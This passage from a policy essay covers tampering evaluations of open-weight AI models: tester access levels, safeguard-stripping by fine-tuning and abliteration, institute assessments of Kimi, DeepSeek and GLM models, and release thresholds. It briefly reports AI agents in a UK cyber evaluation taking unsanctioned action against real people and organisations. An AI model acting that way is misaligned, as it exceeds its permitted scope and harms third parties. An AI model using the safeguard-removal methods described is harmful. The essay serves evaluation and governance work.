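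The institute also has to pay for containment. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It has since changed its test security and says that work remains. A tester who removes a capable agent's refusals will need security at least as strong.

A private auditor can build expertise by testing many companies' models. However, the developer usually chooses the auditor and can choose a more lenient one next time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that an auditor with several clients could unintentionally pass know-how from one company to a competitor.

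Researchers can test released models without anyone's permission. Tse and colleagues list a wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights, and note that red teams can use the same public tools as real adversaries. Academics also have a useful incentive to find failures, since a broken safeguard makes a better paper than one that held, although this may leave failed attacks unpublished. The main limit is money. The largest models in the main *TamperBench* experiment had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that worry governments most have.

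### What each level of access permits

| Access | Tampering tests it permits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Distillation, which needs only the model's answers; prompt tests of a version the developer has already modified | The tester can't try a stronger modification |
| Fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, if the developer turns off its screening | No pruning, weight editing or merging, and usually no changes to activations |
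| Full weights | Everything that a person who downloads the model could try | The tester has to guess what the training data contained and which settings work |
| Weights with training data and documentation | The same attacks, aimed at the model's particular safeguards | The developer has to reveal its most valuable secrets |

Testers most need information about a model's training when the safeguard is data filtering. In UK AISI's study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on exactly the data they had left out to measure how hard it would be to recover the missing ability. A tester who didn't know what the filter had removed could easily fine-tune on the wrong data and overestimate the safeguard.

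These levels are usually called black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information) and white-box (full access to the model's internals). Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access, and reserve white-box access for testers who can also change the training objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" whether an evaluator could tamper with the model, so evaluators would do better to list what they were allowed to do.

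Charnock and colleagues also propose three overall levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. They suggest white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation, as it surely does for an open-weight release near a capability threshold. But they match this level to the "more innovative" practices mentioned in the EU Code, which they place above the current state of the art, so a developer could argue that the Code doesn't yet expect this much access and information.

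### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It includes the lower-bound argument given earlier, that prompts can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A black-box auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

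An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of open models. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, or use interpretability tools to study its internal values for signs of what it has learned. Casper and colleagues admit that the interpretability methods were imperfect, so their case for using them was more of a hope. Their case for fine-tuning was stronger, and the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues a year later supported it.

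Casper and colleagues also worry that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public false confidence, and that early habits tend to become permanent rules. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods", such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. This claim was about source code rather than weights, but accepting it would have pushed the rules towards prompt tests.

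*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Auditors can easily query a model many times, the method works whatever is inside the system, and it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is not true of an open-weight model, because people may be running a modified copy.

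### Leaks, trade secrets and dangerous test data

Developers can reasonably worry that outside testers will leak the weights. This concern is much weaker for a model whose weights they plan to publish, since a leak would mostly bring the release forward by a few weeks. The concern still matters if the test results might persuade the developer to cancel the release.

Trade secrets are a more lasting concern, because a developer that publishes its weights may keep its training data and methods private. Casper and colleagues suggest several protections, such as having the tester develop code on a mock model and then run it on the real one through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. But certain combinations of outputs might let someone reconstruct the weights, and nobody had yet designed an interface that was secure and flexible enough for a full audit.

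Testers could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. These precedents show that secure inspection is possible, but both groups have legal backing that an AI auditor invited by a company lacks.

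Testing can also expose the tester's secrets. To tamper seriously with a model, a biosecurity team may need hazardous questions and training data. If the team uploads these to a developer's fine-tuning service, the developer's staff could see them and train a later model on the questions. A contract could forbid this, but the tester would have trouble checking that the developer complied. With the full weights, the team could keep the material on its own secure machines, but it would then have to protect both the data and the modified model.

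Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, records of who did what, and giving each evaluator only the access their job requires. These are ordinary precautions in other industries. They take staff time, which smaller developers may not have, but spending that time seems reasonable before an irreversible release.

### Testing before it is too late

Outsiders can freely tamper with an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withhold it. For example, when Wei and colleagues reported the weakness of data filtering in biological models, anyone could already download those models. Developers can use the finding to improve the next model, but they can't change the copies people already have.

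Early access would solve this if it came with enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips. A *TamperBench*-style search uses earlier results to choose the next settings, so running its 40 trials one after another at that speed would take 680 hours, or just over 28 days, and a tester with one week would finish only nine. More chips would speed up each trial, but a larger model would slow it down.

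The developer might also change the model while outsiders are testing it. Once the weights are published, anyone can easily check for this by comparing the file with a digital fingerprint the tester recorded. If they don't match, the tester should at least repeat the strongest attacks.

A developer could offer a fine-tuning service as a trial before releasing the weights. In their later paper on open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would typically leave the training data unrestricted in such a trial, to see more realistic misuse. They think malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise harmful data. This seems too optimistic, because someone who expects to download the model soon can wait and do the same work unobserved. A trial that reveals little misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety. The service would be more useful if the developer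 invited skilled red teams to attack the model through it, though they still couldn't test weight editing or pruning.

Other partial releases are further from being practical. The developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also encrypt the whole model and keep control of the inputs, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

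### What public institutes have tested

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have evaluated several leading open-weight models. Their published assessments mostly measure how far these models trail the best closed models, rather than how dangerous they could become if someone modified them.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A government can use rankings like these to follow its competitors, but producing them doesn't require tampering with a model.

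In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. They reported no tampering and made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities. UK AISI says this approach "likely slightly underestimates" what the models can do. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the word "slightly", because specialised cyber training added little to that model's scores. But gpt-oss was one model from a year earlier, and UK AISI did not publish a measurement of the underestimate for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro.

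The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This was unusually good timing, because Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The best American models did much better on both tests.

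Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, so removing refusals might have made little difference. Fine-tuning the model on cyber tasks might have mattered more, but the assessment doesn't report any fine-tuning. The testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The planned release was also four days away, which left little time to respond if they had found something alarming.

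UK AISI came closer to a tampering evaluation in its study of fraud and cybercrime, which covered 14 models. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical help with fraud, but that "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. Testing uncensored models measures the result of other people's modifications, but does not show how much further a determined attacker could go.

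| Published assessment | What it measured | Tampering by the institute |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Capability compared with other models | None in the headline findings |
| UK AISI, fraud and cybercrime (2026) | Practical help with crime | None in the summary, but it included "uncensored" models |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Capability compared with American models | None in the headline findings |
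| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Cyber capability | None reported |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 (2026) | Cyber capability | None reported |

UK AISI knows how to run tampering tests, as the protein study shows. Its researchers also contributed to the experiments by Che and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues. In August 2025, UK AISI warned that people could remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. The institutes may have run tampering tests on frontier models and kept the results confidential. But their published assessments of the leading open-weight models don't include these tests, which UK AISI's own research recommends. Lack of access can't explain the omission for GLM-5.2, because anyone can download its weights.

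### Modified copies on hosting platforms

Sites such as Hugging Face can check a modified model when someone uploads it, before it spreads further. Testing "abliterated" copies for refusals would reveal little, since *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's analysis of how terrorists might misuse AI, found almost no guardrails on them.

It would be better for the original developer to publish how capable the model is once its refusals are removed. A site could then use that result for every copy with only this change, and concentrate on copies that someone has trained further on a dangerous subject, which may be more capable than the original. Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

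To sort copies this way, the site has to know where they came from. It could require uploaders to name the original model and describe their changes. Some would lie, but researchers have developed ways to reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights and to test whether two models came from separate training runs. These methods aren't ready to use across a whole platform, so a site might start with the most downloaded copies.

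A platform also has mixed incentives. It benefits from both a large, open collection and a reputation for safety, and strict checks could send uploaders to another site. Even a diligent platform can check a model only after the developer has published the weights, so its checks can't replace testing before release.

### Publishing results safely

A tester who makes a model dangerous has to decide what to tell the public. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored applying this approach to AI safeguards. Private reporting works for an open-weight model only before release, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

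A public account should include the kinds of tampering, the attacker's budget, the number of attempts, and the scores before and after tampering. The tester can leave out harmful training data, exact settings and hazardous questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that aren't central to the result, and showing the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security.

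Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Qi and colleagues could rerun the tests that TAR's developers had used, which allowed them to discover that TAR was weaker than reported. If a tester withholds the details, a second independent team should therefore receive them in confidence, repeat the strongest attack and publish whether it worked.

How much testers should withhold depends on what attackers already have. Thousands of models without refusals are available online, so describing another way to remove refusals adds little danger, but releasing a new dataset for teaching a model about pathogens could add a lot. In October 2026, UK AISI published tests of whether coding agents could recreate biological AI tools from limited information about them. As agents get better at this, developers will gain less by withholding only the weights, and testers will have to decide more carefully how much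 of a biological method to describe.

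## How should the result of a tampering evaluation affect release?

Once testers have measured what a modified model can do, the developer can use the score in two ways. It can compare the score with a fixed capability threshold and keep the weights private if the modified model crosses it. Or it can estimate marginal risk, the risk that the release would add to what existing models and other tools already make possible, and keep the weights private only if that added risk is too large. Both comparisons are useful, but the fixed threshold should take priority when the two disagree, because small increases in risk from many releases can add up to a large one.

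### The same score under two rules

Suppose testers score modified models from 0 to 1 on dangerous tasks. Under the fixed rule, a developer withholds any model that scores above 0.60. Under the marginal rule, it withholds any model that scores more than 0.05 above the highest-scoring model that people can already download and modify. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Score after tampering | Best model already available | Fixed rule | Marginal rule |
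|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.63 | Withhold | Release |
| B | 0.65 | 0.45 | Withhold | Withhold |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | Release | Withhold |

Models A and B are equally dangerous, but the marginal rule allows A to be released because people can already download something almost as dangerous. This is partly reasonable, since withholding A would deprive honest users of a good model and barely inconvenience an attacker, who would download the other one. The marginal rule is the stricter of the two for model C, because C is much more dangerous than anything already available but still below the level that the developer considers severe.

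The fixed rule is easier for outsiders to check, but only if the developer publishes the threshold and explains it. OpenAI didn't do this for gpt-oss, as METR complained.

### Measuring what a release adds

Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds very little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Comparing models with such baselines is hard to do well, and they note that most evaluations still don't do it systematically.

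The baseline should include only what an attacker could use. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Few criminals could get it, so its high scores don't make it safe to publish the weights of an equally capable model. For an ordinary closed model, the baseline should count only the harmful help a user could get despite its safeguards and monitoring.

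Testers should also tamper with the open models in the baseline, because differences in refusals can hide differences in ability. CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop software exploits. If testers compared GLM-5.2 as released with a new model that refused such work, the new model could look safer even if it was far more capable once someone removed its refusals.

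A marginal comparison also needs more precise measurements than a fixed threshold does, because both scores contain error. If each has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.055 in each direction. A tester with these scores couldn't reliably tell an increase of 0.05 from no increase.

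Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. For this reason, Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities. A model that runs on a laptop would add to the risk even if it scored the same as one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

### The ratchet problem

Suppose the best available model scores 0.45, and every new release scores 0.04 higher than the last. Each release passes the marginal rule, but the score after n releases is 0.45 + 0.04n, so the fourth release scores 0.61, above the fixed threshold, and the tenth scores 0.85. Because each release becomes the baseline for the next, the marginal rule would never stop the series, however dangerous the models became. This ratchet problem is worse for open weights than for closed models, because nobody can withdraw an earlier open-weight release to bring the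 baseline back down.

Each developer can truthfully report that its own model added little beyond existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticises OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models for relying on "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could include those models in its baseline too, although nobody had publicly shown what they could do after tampering.

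The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Under a purely marginal rule, the more cautious company could then publish its own model too, because doing so would now add little risk.

Freezing the baseline on a particular date would partly solve this problem. If developers in the example always compared new models with the original 0.45, the first release would pass at 0.49, and the second would fail at 0.53. But a frozen baseline gradually stops reflecting what attackers can get, so a developer could withhold a model when dozens of equivalents were already available.

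Developers could report how much a model increases risk compared with the models available on a fixed date, as well as compared with today's models. If a company releases a model above its threshold because similar ones are already available, it should give that reason and not describe the risk as low.

A model with a given score can also become less dangerous over time. If software companies fix the flaws it is good at finding, it becomes less useful to criminals. Thinking Machines therefore argues that a model held back today might be safe to release openly later. This is a good reason to reconsider a decision, but the developer would need evidence that the flaws have been fixed, not just that time has passed.

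### How quickly the baseline moves

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which found that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for two leading open models on cyber tasks. The two estimates cover different tasks and use different methods, so they don't show how much the gap has narrowed. But with a lag of 4 to 7 months, a dangerous capability in today's best closed model could be available to anyone within a year.

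UK AISI's estimate was soon out of date. Six weeks after the institute published its results, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, which was one of the two models tested. The table shows results from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known software flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

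| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

These are the company's own figures, and The Standard noted when they were announced that nobody had independently verified them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the published model and found that people could weaken its refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Anthropic also found that the model completed 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours restricted access, so a neutral tester should repeat this work. Still,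 Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in April, and an open model nearly matched it on this test by the end of August. That gap is near the short end of UK AISI's range.

The results also show why the comparison has to cover each kind of harm separately. GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, on a general index of intelligence tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Kimi K3 solved 36 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, about a third as many as GLM-5.3. A developer who looked only at the general index might wrongly conclude that the release added nothing.

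Whether GLM-5.3 added much risk depends on which models it is compared with. It was well behind the best closed models at developing attacks, but well ahead of Kimi K3, which attackers could download and modify. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more relevant to an open release.

A developer should repeat the comparison shortly before release, since new models may have come out during testing. It should also keep the earlier results, so that readers can see whether the estimated marginal risk fell only because a competitor published something dangerous in the meantime.

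### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues try to combine these considerations in a single decision. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies only to models near the frontier in dangerous subjects, and it has four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and how people will use the model. With open weights, this could be anything from a hospital to a criminal's own server.
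- Threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, including malicious users, accidents and flaws that people introduce when they modify the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do to make the harm possible, including after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by fixing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

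The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable in two years, or the reverse.

An open release gives four tiers of actor access to the model, and developers consider each when judging the threat source. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build larger systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have data, money, computing power and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

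The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections from the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or release in stages |
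| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

The green zone is probably the best part of the design. A developer can't put a model there just because the official version refuses dangerous requests, since modified copies must also be acceptable. This fits the framework's position that adversarial fine-tuning tests are necessary before an open release. Without them, the developer would have no sound basis for placing a model in the green zone.

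Tse and colleagues accept the ratchet problem, that small increases can compound into a large one, and advise developers to review the threshold periodically. They also want developers to retest after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or release method, so that a company can't rely on results from an older version.

### What the framework leaves unquantified

The framework has no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, but don't say how to score the dimensions or weigh them against each other. They argue that the capability threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones, without saying how much lower. The four tiers describe attackers without giving budgets, so one company could spend $5,000 and another $500,000, and both could claim to have simulated a "professional team".

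Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same model in different zones, for example if they disagree about whether software companies will fix flaws fast enough to make a strong hacking model tolerable. The framework includes no measurement that would settle the disagreement, so a company that wants to publish can always decide in its own favour, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

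Societal resilience is especially hard to apply because the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people everywhere receive open weights at once. A bank with a large security team might cope with a model that would be disastrous for a small hospital using old software. A developer could reasonably set the threshold based on the least prepared places the model would seriously affect, but Tse and colleagues don't say whether it should.

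The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models at the same level get standardised tests, and models well below get simplified tests. GLM-5.3 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because by Z.AI's figures it was slightly ahead at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them. More seriously, this rule brings back the ratchet, because as closed models improve, an open model of any given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for lighter testing, although it is just as dangerous as before.

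Tse and colleagues don't claim to have resolved every conflict between openness and safety, and a precise threshold based on weak evidence could be worse than an honest judgement. But a developer can still use approximate numbers. Before testing, it could write down the tests, the attacker budget and the score that would move the model out of the green zone. It could still override the result later, as long as it explained why.

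### What a developer can do after a bad result

A developer whose modified model scores too high has several options, and the right one depends on where the danger comes from.

More refusal training won't change much, because the test is based on the assumption that someone will remove it. Retraining on filtered data is more promising if the danger depends on specialised knowledge, as it often does in biology. But retraining means repeating the most expensive part of development, and the evidence that models trained on filtered data resist tampering comes mostly from small models.

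If the danger comes from skills the model learned later in training, the developer could release an earlier version or leave out the relevant training. Someone with enough money could add that training back, so the developer would need to estimate how much doing so would cost. Tse and colleagues also mention research on putting dangerous capabilities in separate parts of a model during pre-training, so that a developer can withhold those parts. This has worked only at small scale so far.

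A hosted fine-tuning service keeps the weights with the developer and gives customers much of what they want from open weights, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that it allows more misuse than ordinary prompting does. A developer could instead let approved researchers download the weights. This keeps more of the scientific benefit, but a single leak could make the weights fully public.

The early stages of a staged release are most useful when defenders can use the extra time. A security team that gets a hacking model first can find flaws in its own software and fix them. It is much less clear what a hospital could do with two weeks' notice of a model that helps people make pathogens.

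A staged release also needs a real possibility that the developer will stop before publishing the weights. If the developer has already announced a publication date, the earlier stages do little to test whether it should go ahead.

Finally, the developer can withhold the weights entirely. This is the surest way to prevent misuse of that model, but it loses all the benefits of openness and doesn't stop a competitor from publishing something similar. Whichever option the developer chooses, it should rerun the tampering tests on the version it plans to release.

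### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI followed a version of the staged approach in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced on 14 August that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

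Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Standard that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so Wagner isn't a neutral observer. The delay did bring defenders some benefit. Z.AI said that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more.

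Z.AI described the jump in the model's cyber ability as a surprise, and wrote in its model card that this ability developed "faster than we expected" during post-training. But Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. Z.AI almost certainly expected some gain, though it may have been surprised by the size.

Z.AI described three protections to The Standard: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it. Z.AI also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It couldn't enforce this on downloaded copies unless the public weights lacked those functions, and nothing in the model card suggests that they lack them. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it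 couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The card for the public weights lists the same scores that Z.AI announced on 14 August, before the two weeks of work. Either the extra safeguards didn't change the model's cyber abilities, or Z.AI didn't repeat the tests. In both cases, the published scores are no evidence that the model became less dangerous during the delay.

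The model card has no results from safety or tampering tests. Z.AI may have run some privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it carried out the step that it called necessary in its own framework, published after the release. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But their source is the company's post of 14 August, which can only show what Z.AI intended to do over the following two weeks.

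Z.AI also hasn't said which zone the model belonged in. The first two weeks looked like yellow, with access restricted to selected partners. Full publication belongs in green, which requires the risk from maliciously modified copies to be acceptable. The best argument for moving from yellow to green would be that defenders had fixed enough flaws in the meantime. Two weeks is a short time for that, because somebody has to write each fix and every user of the software then has to install it.

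Some obstacles to misuse remain. KIberblick puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary computer, though a criminal group could easily rent machines that meet it. The licence requires a security review by Z.AI before certain large companies can host the model commercially, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. That gives Z.AI some influence over big hosting firms, but criminals have no reason to ask for a review. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in a month, so Z.AI couldn't reverse the release now.

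GLM-5.3 is still a better example than a release with no delay and no warning. It shows that a company can postpone releasing a model's weights for safety reasons without abandoning the release. But it is weak evidence that an evaluation can affect release, because Z.AI announced the timetable before finishing the evaluation and hasn't published the result.

### Leaving a margin for later progress

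A tampering test measures what an attacker can do now. People will keep the weights for years, and over that time they will discover better attacks, pay less for computing and connect the model to new tools. A developer therefore shouldn't release a model that scores just below the threshold. It should add a margin for later progress, and release only if

score after tampering + margin ≤ threshold.

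The developer can estimate part of the margin by testing with several budgets. Suppose a model scores 0.40 when the simulated attacker spends $1,000 on computing, 0.46 at $10,000 and 0.52 at $100,000, so that each tenfold increase adds 0.06. If the price of computing halves every year, $10,000 will buy eight times as much after three years. Eight is about 0.9 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, which adds roughly 0.05 to the score. (The scores and the rate of price decline are invented.)

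Better attacks are harder to predict, but developers can look at how much newer attacks have raised the scores of older models. The failed replications of TAR suggest that the increase can be large. For new tools, testers can compare the model's scores with and without a browser or other software. If the developer allows 0.05 for each of the three improvements, the total is 0.46 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.61, and a model that looked comfortably below a threshold of 0.60 now fails. Adding the allowances may be too cautious if the improvements overlap, or not cautious enough if they reinforce each other, so the developer should test combinations where it can.

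GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how large a margin might need to be. Z.AI built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and says that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% on ExploitBench was therefore at least 30 points below what a team with Z.AI's skills and resources could get from that base model. Most attackers have far fewer resources, but the framework's top tier consists of actors with comparable ones. To cover that tier, a developer would have needed a margin of at least 30 points.

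Not every margin should be so large. OpenAI's specialised cyber training added almost nothing to gpt-oss, perhaps because the model had already been through so much reinforcement learning. Developers should estimate the margin separately for each model and each kind of harm, and allow a larger margin where they have tried less training themselves.

How many years the margin should cover depends partly on what other developers do. If more capable open models keep appearing, attackers will soon switch to them and stop improving older ones. But if developers start to respect a fixed threshold, the last model released below it could remain the best one available to attackers for a long time, and they would have reason to keep improving it. A threshold that succeeded in holding back the most dangerous models would therefore need a larger margin.

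## Should tampering evaluations be compulsory, and for which models?

There is a good case for making tampering evaluations compulsory for open-weight models close to the frontier in a dangerous field, as long as weaker models can meet the requirement with a cheap first test. Some people want a broader requirement, some want none, and others think a simpler test would be enough.

### The case for testing every frontier open release

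Casper and colleagues call tampering evaluations "necessary to evaluate real-world risks" from the changes people make to open-weight models. A developer who publishes weights can be almost certain that someone will remove the model's refusals, and can't recall the model when that happens. The developer's last chance to learn what a modified copy can do and still act on it is before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also says that irreversibility makes every step before release "all the more important".

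Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow an open release only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. In an opinion piece for the publication Transformer, the three Centre for Future Generations researchers also appeal to supporters of openness, arguing that one major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

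This position covers fewer models than it might seem to. Tse and colleagues, for instance, limit their framework to models near the frontier to avoid burdening everyone else.

The best argument against a mandate is that a test can be necessary for knowing the risk but still be a poor legal requirement. Casper and colleagues list many unsolved problems with the method, and a statute could lock in a list of attacks that is out of date within a year. Testing only the model may also miss risks. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face likewise wants auditors to examine the whole system.

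Both replies are reasons to write the duty carefully. A law can specify what the developer must show and leave the choice of attacks to guidance that regulators update. Testers can also test the modified model as an agent, as OpenAI did when it gave gpt-oss a terminal and a browser.

### Scaling the duty to the risk and the burden

A second group would make the duty depend on what the model can do and what the test costs. Mougan and colleagues provide the most developed method, based on the three parts of the EU's proportionality principle: suitability, necessity and balance. They illustrate it with ordinary cybersecurity tests, but it also works for tampering evaluations, such as OpenAI's biology tests of the modified gpt-oss.

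A suitable evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | OpenAI's biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Do the conditions resemble real ones? | Partly. The simulated attacker had money, skill and a browser, but the model only answered questions. |
| Sensitive | Can the test detect meaningful changes? | Yes. On one test, the score went from about 0% to above the experts' once the refusals were gone. |
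| Specific | Does it measure something the harm depends on? | Yes. Two tests covered faulty laboratory protocols, where a novice would probably need help. |
| Rigorous | Is the measurement sound? | Partly. Outside reviewers improved it, but OpenAI kept its thresholds private. |

The biology tests are adequate, though imperfect. The cyber ranges in the same study are less sensitive, because no model solved any of them without help. A regulator would therefore have to judge each test in a study separately.

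An evaluation is necessary if every less burdensome alternative would reveal less. Prompt tests are less burdensome, but they would have revealed almost nothing on one of the biology tests, because the released gpt-oss refused every question. Removing the refusals and adding a browser also takes less work than specialised training, and it produced most of the gain. In hindsight, OpenAI learned little about the model's biology capabilities from the specialised training that it couldn't have learned with less work, but it could find this out only by doing the training. Testers who skipped this step with GLM-5.2 would have missed the 30 points that Z.AI later gained on one hacking test by training the same base model further.

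Mougan and colleagues also count intrusiveness as a burden, for example when a test requires access to sensitive parts of a model. Intrusiveness matters less when the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

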